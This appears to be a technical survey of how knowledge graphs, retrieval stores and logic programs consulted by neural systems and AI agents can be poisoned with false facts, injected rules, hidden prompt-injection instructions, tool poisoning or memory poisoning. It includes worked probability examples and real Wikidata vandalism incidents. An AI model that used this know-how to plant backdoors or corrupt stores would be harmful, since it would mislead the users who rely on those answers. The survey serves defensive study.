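# Poisoned facts and injected rules in the knowledge bases that neural systems consult

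## What is a symbolic knowledge base, and how does a neural system use one?

A knowledge base is a store of explicit facts, and sometimes rules, that a computer system looks up or reasons over. Its entries are symbolic, meaning that a person can read each one, such as a named company, a named relation or a stated condition. A neural network stores its knowledge in very many numerical weights, and nobody can open the network and delete a single fact. In a neural-symbolic system, a neural network and a symbolic knowledge base or reasoner produce the output together.

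Some researchers reserve that term for systems whose learning and logic components are trained together. Others, as *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity* (Hakim, Adil and colleagues, 2025) describes, also apply it to language models that call a formal reasoning tool. The broader sense is more useful for security because all these systems have much the same weakness. They treat the contents of the knowledge base as true, so anyone who can change those contents can change the output. Knowledge poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or deleting facts in a knowledge base, or in the sources that feed it, to mislead its users. Rule injection means getting a false or harmful rule into the set that a system applies.

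Many of these stores are knowledge graphs, in which every fact links two entities by a named relation. Each fact is written as a triple (subject, relation, object), such as (Santiago, capital_of, Chile). In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) date the modern use of the name to 2012, when Google announced its Knowledge Graph, and companies including Amazon and Uber followed with their own. Other graphs are public. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) sorts knowledge bases by how they are built. Specialists curate some, such as the medical vocabulary UMLS, volunteers write others, such as Wikidata, and programs extract the rest from web pages or free text.

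### Two facts and a rule

Suppose a manufacturer keeps a small knowledge graph about the companies it buys from. It contains a supplier S, an auditing firm F, and these two triples:

- (S, audited_by, F)
- (F, has_status, accredited)

It also contains a rule. A supplier is approved if it is audited by a firm that is accredited:

- (x, audited_by, y) and (y, has_status, accredited) → (x, has_status, approved)

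This is a Horn rule, an if-then rule with exactly one conclusion, called the head, and one or more conditions, called the body. Grounding the rule means replacing the variables x and y with particular entities so that it applies to actual facts. With S for x and F for y, both conditions match stored triples, so the conclusion (S, has_status, approved) follows even though nobody entered it.

The two triples and the rule form a derivation, a set of facts and rules that yields a conclusion. If any of them is removed, this derivation fails, but the conclusion may still follow from another one. For example, a second accredited firm might also have audited S, which would give a separate derivation of the same conclusion.

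Trying every possible grounding quickly becomes impractical. *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* (2025) runs tests on FB15k-237, a benchmark graph with 14,505 entities, where a rule with three variables has about three trillion groundings. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) explains the alternative, which is to instantiate only what a given question needs. A common method is backward chaining. To find out whether S is approved, the program looks for a rule whose head matches the question, turns the conditions in the rule's body into new questions, and continues until it reaches stored facts.

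In a classic logic program, every branch of a proof must end in a stored fact. Some neural-symbolic systems relax this requirement. *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* describes a variant that uses a network's score for a condition missing from the store. In such a system, a missing accreditation weakens the case for S but doesn't necessarily block it.

The meaning of an absent triple depends on convention. Under the closed-world assumption, a fact that is not in the store is treated as false, so if the graph has no accreditation triple for F, then F is treated as not accredited. Under the open-world assumption, F's accreditation status is unknown. Deleting a fact can therefore change an answer to "no" under the first assumption or to "unknown" under the second.

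### Models that learn from the graph

Conclusions drawn from rules are as sound as their premises, but a learned pattern can lead to a false conclusion even when the facts it was learned from are true. Hogan and colleagues give the example of capital cities, of which 187 out of 195 have an international airport. A program may therefore predict an airport for any capital with a confidence of about 0.96, and it will be wrong about Vaduz, which has none. Most large graphs have many gaps, and much research aims to fill them by this kind of generalisation.

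The usual tool is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents an entity, a relation or a text. TransE, a simple and much-studied model, treats a relation as a step from one point to another. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2022) gives TransE's score for a triple with subject h, relation r and object t as −‖h + r − t‖, the negative of the distance between where the step lands and the object.

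Suppose, in two dimensions, that S is at (1, 2) and audited_by is the step (2, 0), which leads from S to (3, 2). If F is at that point, the triple (S, audited_by, F) scores 0, the best possible score. A firm G at (3, 5) is three units away, so the triple (S, audited_by, G) scores −3. Training moves all the points and steps so that stored triples score higher than invented ones. Since a graph seldom lists facts known to be false, the training procedure picks unknown triples at random and labels them false.

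Link prediction is the task of ranking candidate entities to fill the gap in an incomplete triple, such as (S, audited_by, ?). Researchers hide some true triples, have the model score every candidate, and note the rank of the hidden answer. Two measures then condense the ranks into a number between 0 and 1. MRR, the mean reciprocal rank, is the average of one over the right answer's rank. Hits@k is the share of queries whose right answer lands in the top k. Here are three invented queries, in which T and U are further suppliers:

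| Query | Rank of the right answer | One over the rank | In the top 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (S, audited_by, ?) | 1 | 1.00 | yes |
| (T, audited_by, ?) | 4 | 0.25 | yes |
| (U, located_in, ?) | 20 | 0.05 | no |

MRR is (1.00 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 3, or about 0.43. Hits@1 is 1/3 and Hits@10 is 2/3.

MRR and Hits@10 respond differently when right answers drop in rank. If the first answer slips from rank 1 to rank 2, MRR falls to 0.27 and Hits@10 does not change. If the third slips from 20 to 200, MRR falls by less than 0.02 and Hits@10 is again unchanged. So an attack that pushes right answers out of first place sharply lowers MRR and Hits@1 but may leave Hits@10 unchanged.

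Supplier T may have several auditors, and a model should not be penalized for ranking one correct auditor above another. Most work therefore uses what *HERGC* (2025) calls the filtered setting, which removes other known true answers from the list before computing the rank. Scores also depend on the number of entities. Rank 10 is poor among 14 entities but excellent among 40,000, and Hoyt and colleagues found that MRR tended to be lower on larger datasets for this reason. A 0.1 fall in MRR is therefore not directly comparable between graphs.

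A system can also use embeddings to answer questions that take several steps. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a security analyst who asks how to mitigate the malware that targets BusyBox, a software package, and launches denial-of-service attacks. The system starts from the embeddings of BusyBox and of the attack type. Learned functions map each to a region of related malware, another function finds where the two regions overlap, and a final one maps the overlap to the matching mitigations. The answer is the entity nearest the resulting point, in this case resetting credentials, the remedy for the Mirai malware. The main attraction of this method is that it can still find the answer when a link is missing from the graph, whereas exact matching would fail.

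In these systems, the store holds triples, and the model learns embeddings and the functions that operate on them. After training, the model answers from what it has learned, so changing a triple has no effect until the model is retrained.

Foundation models for knowledge graphs are a growing exception. *Boosting Knowledge Graph Foundation Models via Enhanced Negative Sampling* (2026) describes how they train on several graphs and then make predictions on another whose entities and relations were not in the training data. *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* (2026) lists ULTRA, TRIX and MOTIF as examples. These models compute their representations from the graph they are given at query time, so a false triple in that graph can affect their predictions without any retraining.

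### Networks that feed a logic program

A second design keeps the reasoning explicit and uses the network only for perception. The standard example is DeepProbLog, a programming language that Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) built by extending an existing language for probabilistic logic. A DeepProbLog program consists of facts, rules and "neural predicates", which are conditions whose truth a network estimates from raw input.

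Their best-known demonstration adds handwritten digits. The network takes an image and assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. An ordinary rule states that the answer is the sum of the two digits. If the network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 for a 3 and 0.1 for an 8, and gives the second a probability of 1 for a 5, the program calculates that the sum is 8 with probability 0.9 and 13 with probability 0.1. Training uses pairs of images labelled only with their sum. The network still learns to recognise single digits, because the error in the sum passes back through the rule to the network's weights.

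*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same language for less tidy tasks. In one, a network classifies a garment in a photograph, and the rules accept the class only if the garment suits the same season as a given second item and covers a different part of the body. In another, a network detects 21 yes-or-no features of a traffic scene, and the rules derive from them whether a car may go forward, stop, turn left or turn right. One rule forbids going forward and stopping at the same time.

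For the supplier, the network might learn to read the auditor's name off a scanned certificate. The program then looks up the firm's accreditation in the store and applies the approval rule, which is also held there. DeepProbLog grounds its program afresh for each question, so a change to a fact or a rule takes effect at the next query. A rule altered before training does further harm, because the training signal passes through it and shapes what the network learns to recognise.

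### Language models that retrieve by similarity

A language model can use a knowledge graph at several stages. *Position* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that add facts from a graph to the training text, methods that add graph modules to a trained model, and methods that check a finished draft against a graph and have the model revise whatever disagrees. With this last kind of method, an error in the graph can cause the model to introduce an error into a correct draft.

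The more flexible arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches material from a store and gives it to a language model before the model answers. Usually, software cuts documents into passages and computes an embedding for each, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. It embeds the user's question in the same way, picks the nearest passages and pastes them into the model's prompt. The passages may state facts ("F holds an accreditation") or rules ("approve suppliers that an accredited firm has audited"). In either case, the software selects passages for their similarity to the question, without checking whether they are true.

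GraphRAG fetches from a graph built out of documents. In the version that Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, developed at Microsoft, the work goes as follows:

1. Software splits the documents into chunks, and a language model lists the entities and relationships in each chunk with a short description of every one.
2. Mentions with exactly the same name become one node. Repeated mentions of a relationship become one link, and the number of repetitions becomes its weight.
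3. A clustering algorithm divides the graph into nested communities of closely connected entities.
4. The language model writes a summary of each community, starting at the bottom of the hierarchy and reusing the lower summaries for the higher ones.
5. When a question arrives, the model drafts a partial answer from each batch of summaries, scores each draft from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, discards the zeros, and composes the final answer from the best of the rest.

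None of these steps checks whether a document is correct. Edge and colleagues also note that the extracted relationships and claims may not appear explicitly in the text. Other systems search the graph itself by meaning. *FG-RAG* (2025), for example, merges entities that have the same name and stores embeddings of their combined descriptions in a database, so that a question can be matched to them directly.

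The store here consists of passages, or of a graph and its summaries. The language model has learned to read and write in general and learns nothing new from the store, so changes to the store take effect without retraining. However, the software must index a new or altered document before it can affect answers. This means embedding the document and, in GraphRAG, also extracting its content for the graph and summarising it. Indexing can be slow, and Wang and colleagues cite a figure of 281 minutes for a million tokens (units of text somewhat shorter than a word).

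They add that most systems work from static snapshots and rebuild the whole graph even for small changes. This is out of date for Microsoft's own software. Microsoft's *Moving to GraphRAG 1.0* introduced a command that identifies new content and merges it into the existing index. *A Unified Framework for Context-Aware and Relation-Aware Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) names two more systems, LightRAG and HippoRAG, that add new documents as they arrive. A false document may therefore enter one installation only at a scheduled rebuild, but enter another at the next routine update.

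### Agents that query the graph

An agent is a language model that works in steps and calls tools between them. When one of its tools is a graph database, the agent writes a structured query in a language such as SPARQL or Cypher, and the database returns exactly the entries that match. To list the approved suppliers, the agent would ask for every x and y such that x has the relation audited_by to y and y has the status accredited. Whether F matches depends on whether its triple is in the database, not on how close its meaning is to the query's.

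Formal queries are exact, so they can answer some questions that similarity search cannot. *Beyond Vector Similarity* (2026) gives counting and set complements as examples. "How many suppliers has F audited?" and "Which suppliers have no accredited auditor?" both depend on the graph as a whole, and there may be no single passage that resembles the answer. But adding or removing one triple can change the result, and the agent receives that result with no indication of uncertainty.

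The store holds triples and perhaps rules. The model has learned to write queries and interpret results, and its weights don't need to contain anything about this particular graph. A change to a stored triple takes effect at the next query.

Derived facts can behave differently depending on how the database applies its rules. Hogan and colleagues describe two strategies. Query rewriting leaves the data unchanged and expands each query to cover whatever the rules imply, so the answers always reflect the current facts. Materialisation applies the rules in advance and writes the conclusions into the graph as ordinary triples, so (S, has_status, approved) is stored beside the facts that produced it. If the manufacturer later finds that F's accreditation was false and deletes it, S remains approved until the database recomputes or retracts its conclusions.

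## Who can corrupt a knowledge base, and what do they gain?

Suppose firm F has lost its accreditation and the manufacturer has deleted the triple (F, has_status, accredited), so supplier S no longer meets the approval rule. S can regain its approval by getting that triple back into the graph, or by getting the rule changed so that accreditation no longer matters. It doesn't have to pass a new audit or interfere with any neural network. How hard this is depends on who can add to the store.

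### Ways in

An attacker can corrupt a knowledge base without access to the system by publishing false reports. If software builds the graph by extracting facts from documents, S can post a notice of F's accreditation on a website that the software reads. Xi and colleagues describe security intelligence as exposed because new attacks appear so quickly that its graphs have to take in reports from open sources. Medical graphs draw more on curated material, but as they grow, their maintainers increasingly need third-party datasets, which also contain misinformation.

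An attacker may also take over a source that the software already reads. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes how this could work for the training data of language models. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content. In either case, the document itself is evidence of the attack, but an investigator can trace the false triple to it only if the extraction software stored the source with the triple.

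Anyone can edit Wikidata, an open knowledge graph, even without an account. Its revision history records every edit under a unique number but may not identify the person who made it. In *Towards Vandalism Detection in Knowledge Bases*, Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2015) found that 86% of the vandalism came from anonymous users, mostly from internet addresses with no earlier vandalism on Wikidata. A company that copies the triples into its own graph may also omit the revision history.

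Organisations share rules as well as facts. Security teams exchange rules for recognising malware, and developers publish "skills", which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that equip an agent for a task. A contributor needs an account and, in a moderated collection, a reviewer's approval. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an attack called a rug pull. The attacker publishes a harmless component, waits until people rely on it, and then releases a malicious update. This can work because users tend to examine a component more closely when they first adopt it. A version history, if the collection keeps one, shows which account made the change, but that account's record will have been clean until then.

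An import pipeline fetches documents from the sources, extracts facts and writes them to the graph. Compromising it takes much more access, since the attacker must alter the pipeline's code, its settings or a library it uses. In return, the false triples look like ordinary imports and can be attributed to a plausible source. The evidence is in code repositories and deployment logs, where someone inspecting the graph may not think to look.

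Finally, an attacker can write to the database directly. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that query a corrupted graph, describes a common arrangement in which every agent reaches the database through one shared session. The database does not check what each user may do, so anyone who can query it through that session can also edit it. An outsider might trick an employee into running a prepared query. Programs on a user's machine may also inherit cached credentials, which could give an outsider the same access as an insider. A log of such a session can show when a triple changed, but not who changed it. If the attacker alters an existing entry instead of adding one, the entry keeps its genuine record of origin.

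### What the attacker wants

Xi and colleagues define an attacker's aim in terms of Q*, the set of queries the attacker wants to affect. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants wrong answers to the queries in Q*, and any wrong answer will do. In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses an answer a* and a trigger p*, a pattern that may occur in a query. Q* is then the set of all queries that contain p*, and the attacker wants the system to answer each of them with a*. In both attacks, the attacker also wants answers to queries outside Q* to change as little as possible.

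In one backdoor example, any question about mitigating malware that targets BusyBox triggers the attacker's chosen answer, which is to reset credentials. Resetting credentials works against Mirai but not against Brickerbot, which also targets BusyBox. Brickerbot's author would gain time while analysts applied a useless fix.

For the manufacturer, a targeted attack might come from a rival who wants any result for S other than "approved". A backdoor might make the system approve every supplier that F has audited. With an explicit rule, the false accreditation triple is enough to do this, because it completes a derivation for each of those suppliers. In a model that answers from embeddings, one triple isn't guaranteed to have this effect.

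An untargeted attack spoils answers in general. It suits a saboteur or a vandal, but widespread errors are easier to notice. Xi and colleagues' taxonomy has no class for it, although their introduction mentions "targeted and untargeted attacks". They seem to use that phrase for their backdoor and targeted classes. Other authors may well call an attack untargeted when the attacker has no particular wrong answer in mind, so it is safer to check each paper's definition than to rely on the label.

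The taxonomy also includes query misguiding, Xi and colleagues' term for an attack that leaves the knowledge base unchanged. A malware author can make the program display extra behaviour, so that an analyst who describes that behaviour submits a misleading query. The attacker can only add false evidence, since the real behaviour remains visible. Checking the graph won't reveal this attack because every triple in it may be true. An attacker can also combine query misguiding with poisoned facts.

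### What the attacker knows

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the graph, the model and the queries. Xi and colleagues allow for full, partial or no knowledge of the graph and of the model. Partial knowledge of the graph means having a surrogate, a smaller graph whose facts all appear in the real one. Partial knowledge of the model means knowing, for example, what type of embedding it uses but not its exact architecture. Knowledge of the queries covers those used in training and those users will ask later.

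ROAR, the attack the researchers built to test these threats, assumes the attacker has partial knowledge of the graph and model but doesn't know the queries. By default, the attacker's surrogate graph contained 70% of the facts in the security graph and 50% of those in the medical and general ones. Assuming a partial copy is reasonable when a graph draws on public sources, but the researchers made their surrogates by deleting facts at random, which leaves some coverage of every subject. A real attacker would more likely have all of the public facts and none of the private ones, and might know nothing about the area that matters to the attack.

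How much an attacker needs to know also depends on the design of the system. An attacker can better predict how a false triple will shift embeddings by training a similar model on a similar graph. To mislead an agent that looks up F's status, the attacker needs the right entity and relation names, which anyone who can query the graph can look up. An outsider can start with less knowledge because, as MITRE notes, public documentation may reveal which sources a retrieval system indexes, and so may the system's answers when they refer to those sources.

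### False facts, false instructions and changed weights

Several related attacks could lead to the same wrongful approval of S. They differ in what the attacker changes:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge poisoning | A fact in the store, or a source it is built from | A false triple gives F an accreditation |
| Rule injection | A rule that the system applies | A new rule approves any supplier with an audit, accredited or not |
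| Prompt injection | The instructions that reach a language model | A sentence hidden in a certificate orders the model to approve S |
| Training-data poisoning | The examples a model learns from, and so its weights | Mislabelled scans teach the network to misread auditors' names |
| Tool poisoning | A tool's description, code or responses | A lookup tool's description tells the agent to skip the accreditation check |

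As Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues stress, an agent that receives a false fact can reason correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. A filter that searches retrieved material for suspicious commands will miss a false fact such as "F is accredited" because it contains no command.

A stored rule can be both knowledge and instruction. In a logic program, the approval rule can only derive that a supplier is approved. If a retrieval system pastes the same rule into a language model's prompt, as "approve suppliers that an accredited firm has audited", it becomes an instruction like any other text there. An attacker who can edit that passage could add an order to ignore missing documents or to send data elsewhere. This edit would be both rule injection and prompt injection, and the damage it could do depends on what the model is able to do.

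In some systems, there is also no distinction between poisoning the knowledge base and poisoning the training data. A link prediction model trains on the graph itself, so inserting a false triple does both. If an agent also queries that graph, the same triple misleads the agent without changing its weights.

Agent memory is another mixed case. Many assistants store notes from one conversation for use in later ones, and a note such as "the user prefers supplier S" is worded as a fact but works as a standing instruction. According to Roval AI's *Agent memory poisoning*, Microsoft's security researchers documented 50 attempts to poison assistants' memories in a 60-day window, involving 31 companies. The motive was marketing, since a poisoned memory biases later recommendations. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues classify these cases as the injection of persistent instructions rather than the corruption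 of a factual store.

### What has happened in deployed systems

The best measurements come from Wikidata. For their 2015 study, Heindorf and colleagues took all 24 million edits that people, rather than bots, had made by November 2014. They counted an edit as vandalism if someone had reversed it with "rollback", a command reserved for about 200 administrators and trusted users. That gave 103,205 edits, or about 0.4%. A reviewer checked a thousand of them by hand and found that 86% were vandalism.

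About 40% of the vandalism was in structured content (triples and links to Wikipedia). Most of the rest was in labels and descriptions, which are easier to deface. The footballer Cristiano Ronaldo's entry was vandalised most, with 47 cases. But 70% of all cases were the only one in their entry's history, so a watch list of popular targets would miss most of them.

Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2017), in *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017*, repeated the count up to June 2016 and found that 198,147 of 82 million edits, about 0.24%, had been rolled back. *A Production Oriented Approach for Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (2017) gives a rate of 0.1% to 0.2% for edits that were recent at the time.

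These figures cover only the vandalism that somebody caught. In the earlier study, the reviewer also checked a thousand edits that nobody had reversed and found that 11 were vandalism. Heindorf and colleagues used this miss rate of about 1% to estimate that some 800,000 cases of vandalism had gone undetected, about four for every one caught. That would put the true vandalism rate above 1%. But the estimate rests on only 11 edits, and all these counts are about ten years old.

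*Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) reports that 6% to 8% of the edits in its dataset were reversed. This is not the rate for Wikidata as a whole, because the dataset includes every reversed edit but only a sample of the others. The paper also shows why vandalism gets through. Wikidata receives about ten edits a second, too many for volunteers to check one by one, and vandalism in languages other than English lasts more than twice as long as vandalism in English.

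Some false edits to Wikidata have reached the public through other companies' products. Trokhymovych and colleagues recount that in 2017, after someone vandalised Wikidata's entry for Bulgaria, iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem got the answer "Despacito", a pop song. In 2018, Apple's voice assistant Siri told people that the comics writer Stan Lee had died on July 2, though he was still alive. Gizmodo's *Siri Erroneously Told People Stan Lee Was Dead* traces the error to a single Wikidata user who had added a date of death.

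Correcting the source quickly did not always help. In May 2018 someone added "Nazism" to the ideologies listed on Wikipedia's page for the California Republican Party. An editor removed it within a minute, but the journalism institute Poynter (2018) reports that Google had apparently copied the page by then and showed the word in its search results. BuzzFeed News' *This Is Why Siri Has An Offensive Answer When You Ask It* describes Siri's racist answer to the question "What is an Indian?", which seems to have come from a stored copy of a vandalised Wikipedia page.

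These incidents show that a person with no special skill or access could change what a widely used assistant told the public. Only experiments have so far shown anyone planning a backdoor or calculating which triple would do the most damage. Xi and colleagues attacked models they had trained themselves, and Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues planted false entries in a working company graph and then removed them. None of the public incidents involved a false Horn rule. But people noticed the anthem and the death date because the answers were absurd or easy to check. A false accreditation for an obscure auditing firm would be neither absurd nor easy to check, so the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that such attacks don't occur.

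### Where official taxonomies put it

MITRE's ATLAS has the closest match, a technique called AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, which means manipulating data in a source that an agent reads through a tool. The entry names databases and knowledge bases, and covers both false information and hidden instructions. It classifies a tool that works correctly but returns corrupted data as a case of data poisoning, not tool poisoning. ATLAS has a separate entry, RAG Poisoning, for documents that a retrieval system indexes.

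MITRE created the tool-data entry in ATLAS in November 2025. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues were therefore not quite right when their May 2026 paper said that ATLAS did not yet distinguish corrupting a store at run time from corrupting training data. An earlier version of the entry's definition, which survives in MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, already included false or misleading information, but described it as content placed on the victim's system and gave documents as the example. MITRE revised the entry on July 31, 2026, and it now clearly covers knowledge graphs.

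MITRE also grades how well established each technique is. It rates tool data poisoning "feasible", RAG poisoning "demonstrated" and tool poisoning "realized". "Feasible" is the lowest grade, and it looks too low for tool data poisoning, given the experiment on a working company graph.

NIST classifies attacks on generative AI partly by what the attacker controls. "Training data control" allows data poisoning. "Resource control" is the ability to modify documents or web pages that a model will read at run time, which includes entries in a knowledge base. However, NIST links resource control to indirect prompt injection, a term that suggests hidden instructions rather than false facts. A false fact is easier to classify by the attacker's objective. NIST would call it an integrity violation because it makes the system's output serve the attacker's purpose.

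OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of security risks, divides the subject between two lists. It released its current Top 10 for language model applications in August (OWASP, 2026). That list includes both "data and model poisoning" and "vector and embedding weaknesses", according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, from the glossary of the security vendor CyberSaint, puts corrupted training and embedding data in the first category and poisoned documents in retrieval systems in the second.

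OWASP's separate list for agents has an entry called Memory and Context Poisoning. In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (OWASP, 2026), a co-lead of the entry explains that it concerns agents that carry untrusted input forward rather than just processing it. *OWASP ASI06*, a guide from another vendor, Vectorize, applies the entry to retrieval stores, conversation history and shared context.

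The same false accreditation could therefore be classified as tool data poisoning, an integrity violation, or memory and context poisoning, depending on whose list the manufacturer uses. A corrupted approval rule is harder to classify because ATLAS would count it as tool data poisoning if the agent looked it up in a database, but as tool poisoning if it arrived in a skill's instruction file.

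## How does a false fact or rule reach a decision, and when is it absorbed?

A false entry in a knowledge base changes a decision only if some derivation uses it and the other derivations do not already determine the answer. Adding probabilities to the supplier example makes this precise.

Suppose the manufacturer's software extracts facts from documents and gives each one a probability of being true. As before, a supplier is approved if an accredited firm has audited it. The store holds (S, audited_by, A) with probability 0.9. It also holds (A, has_status, accredited), but with probability 0.2, because recent notices suggest that A's accreditation has lapsed. If the two facts are independent, the derivation holds with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The manufacturer approves suppliers automatically at 0.8 or above, so it does not automatically approve S.

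S then publishes a false report that another firm, B, has audited it. The software extracts (S, audited_by, B) with probability 0.9. B really is accredited, and the store gives that fact a probability of 0.95, so the new derivation holds with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Approval now fails only if both derivations fail, which has probability 0.82 × 0.145, or about 0.12, so the probability of approval is about 0.88 and S passes.

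One false triple was enough because a true one completed the derivation. An employee who checked B's accreditation would find nothing wrong.

### Counting possible worlds

Adding the two derivations' probabilities would give 0.18 + 0.855 = 1.035, which is impossible for a probability. The sum double-counts the cases in which both derivations hold.

Probabilistic logic systems such as DeepProbLog avoid this by summing over possible worlds. As Manhaeve and colleagues explain, each uncertain fact is independently true or false, and every combination of true and false facts is one world. The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its parts. The probability of a conclusion is the total for all the worlds in which the facts and rules yield it. The supplier example has four uncertain facts and therefore 16 worlds, which fall into four groups:

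| Derivation through A | Derivation through B | Probability | S approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | 0.154 | yes |
| holds | fails | 0.026 | yes |
| fails | holds | 0.701 | yes |
| fails | fails | 0.119 | no |

Most of the approval comes from worlds in which only the derivation with the false fact holds.

The number of possible worlds doubles with every uncertain fact, so DeepProbLog doesn't list them. It grounds the program for the question and rewrites the result as a logical formula over the facts. It then compiles the formula into a diagram whose alternatives never overlap. Working upwards from the facts, it multiplies probabilities where conditions must all hold and adds them where there are alternatives. The formula also shows which facts support the answer.

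Multiplying the chances of failure, as in the supplier example, gives the right answer only if the derivations share no uncertain fact. In an example from Manhaeve and colleagues, Mary calls if the alarm rings and she hears it, and she hears it with probability 0.5. The alarm rings if there is a burglary (0.1) or an earthquake (0.2). Treating the two derivations as independent would give a 0.145 probability that she calls. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14, where 0.28 is the probability that the alarm rings, because both derivations need Mary to hear it. A shared fact is also a good target for an attacker who wants to suppress a conclusion, since deleting it breaks every derivation that uses it.

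### How much one fact matters

Let q be the probability that the store gives to the false audit. The probability of approval is then

P = 1 − 0.82 × (1 − 0.95q)

and its derivative with respect to q is 0.82 × 0.95 = 0.78. This is the sensitivity of the conclusion to the fact. The 0.82 is the probability that no other derivation yields approval, and the 0.95 is the probability that the rest of the new derivation holds. Since P is a linear function of q, the sensitivity gives the whole effect of the attack: 0.9 × 0.78 is 0.70, which takes S from 0.18 to 0.88.

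A false fact is absorbed when either factor is small. If the probability that B is accredited were only 0.05, the same false audit would raise the probability of S's approval to 0.22. If S already had an honest derivation with probability 0.97, the false audit could add at most 0.03.

Redundancy also protects against deletion. Suppose S has two sound audits, each giving a derivation with probability 0.855. The probability of approval is then 0.98, and a rival who deletes one audit lowers it to 0.855, which is still above the threshold. To block approval, the rival has to find and break both derivations, whereas a supplier who wants a false approval needs to complete only one.

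*When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2011) proves a related result for belief networks, which are graphs of linked probabilities. It derives an upper limit on how fast an answer can change when one probability in the network changes, and this limit approaches zero as the answer approaches 0 or 1. The result covers only small changes to an existing probability, so it does not protect a very improbable conclusion from an attacker who inserts a fact, which moves the fact's probability from 0 to 0.9 in one step. Even if S had started with no audits, the false one would have brought it to 0.855.

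DeepProbLog already calculates these derivatives for training. In the alarm example, they are 0.45 for the earthquake and 0.4 for the burglary. The maintainers of a knowledge base, or an attacker with a copy of the program, could use the same calculation to list the facts an approval depends on most.

### Facts compared with rules

Now suppose that the attacker leaves the facts alone and injects a rule that every registered supplier is approved:

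- (x, has_status, registered) → (x, has_status, approved), with weight 0.9

*On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) formally defines such a weight in ProbLog, the language that DeepProbLog extends. A ProbLog program is a set of rules with probabilities that defines a probability distribution over ordinary logic programs, each containing some of those rules. The injected rule is present with probability 0.9 and approves every registered supplier whenever it is present.

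If the registrations are certain, every registered supplier now has an approval probability of at least 0.9. A company that nobody has audited goes from 0 to 0.9. S, without its false audit, goes from 0.18 to 1 − 0.82 × 0.1 ≈ 0.92. All of them pass the manufacturer's threshold of 0.8, as will any company that registers next year.

A false audit, by contrast, helps only the supplier it names. An attacker would need about a thousand false triples to get the same result for a thousand suppliers. A rule can do more damage than a fact because it supplies a new derivation for every set of entities that meets its conditions.

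But a rule's conditions may rarely be met. A rule that approves registered suppliers in one small town might apply to a single company. A rule's weight may also be too low to matter. With a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.9, the injected rule would raise S only to 0.26. And even with a weight of 0.9, it would change few decisions if nearly all registered suppliers already had sound approvals.

A single false fact can affect many decisions. If a firm has audited 400 suppliers, a false accreditation for that firm completes 400 derivations, more than a narrow rule would. Counting the decisions an entry would change is therefore a better way to estimate the damage than asking whether the entry is a fact or a rule.

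In all these examples, adding a fact or rule can only make approval more likely, because Horn rules have no "unless" conditions. Many real programs do have them. The driving program that Corallo and colleagues used lets a car move forward only if there is no obstacle, so adding a false obstacle removes the conclusion that the car can move forward.

### When corrupted knowledge also trains the network

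In the examples so far, deleting the false entry would restore the right answers, but it may not if a network was trained with the entry in place.

Suppose the manufacturer trains a network to read auditors' names from scanned certificates, with only "approved" and "rejected" as labels. As in the digit example, the error passes back through the rules to the network's weights, and the size of each adjustment depends on the derivative calculated above.

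The injected rule reduces that derivative to a tenth, from 0.78 to 0.08, because the certificate now matters only in the 10% of cases when the rule is absent. The network therefore learns little from approved suppliers, since the rule already accounts for their approval. Rejected suppliers still have their full effect under the usual logarithmic loss, and they make the network less likely to read the names of accredited firms. The network will probably recognise accredited auditors poorly, and deleting the rule would not fix this without retraining.

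A defective rule set can also teach a network to report false facts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) explains that when the rules allow the right label to follow from the wrong concepts, a flexible network may learn those concepts and still score well. Researchers call the general problem a reasoning shortcut.

*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) gives an example from a test about family relations, in which the reasoning program was too limited to derive the right answer from the true relations. The network trained with it falsely reported that Benjamin was the son of Timothy, and the program then produced the right answer. Nobody had attacked this program, but an attacker who deleted a necessary rule before training could push a network toward the same kind of error.

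*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on corrupted rules in training. The rules it studies are axioms, general statements about which concepts can occur together. An axiom can be hard, making a combination impossible, or soft, making it less probable.

They illustrate the difference with a traffic signal that has a red and a green light. A correct axiom states that the two are never on together. Suppose someone adds a false axiom that the two are never both off. If this axiom is hard, any label that requires both lights to be off has a probability of exactly zero for any input. The training signal for those examples also vanishes, because no small change in the network's output can raise the probability above zero. If the axiom is soft, the combination becomes less probable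 but remains possible, and the network can still learn from those examples.

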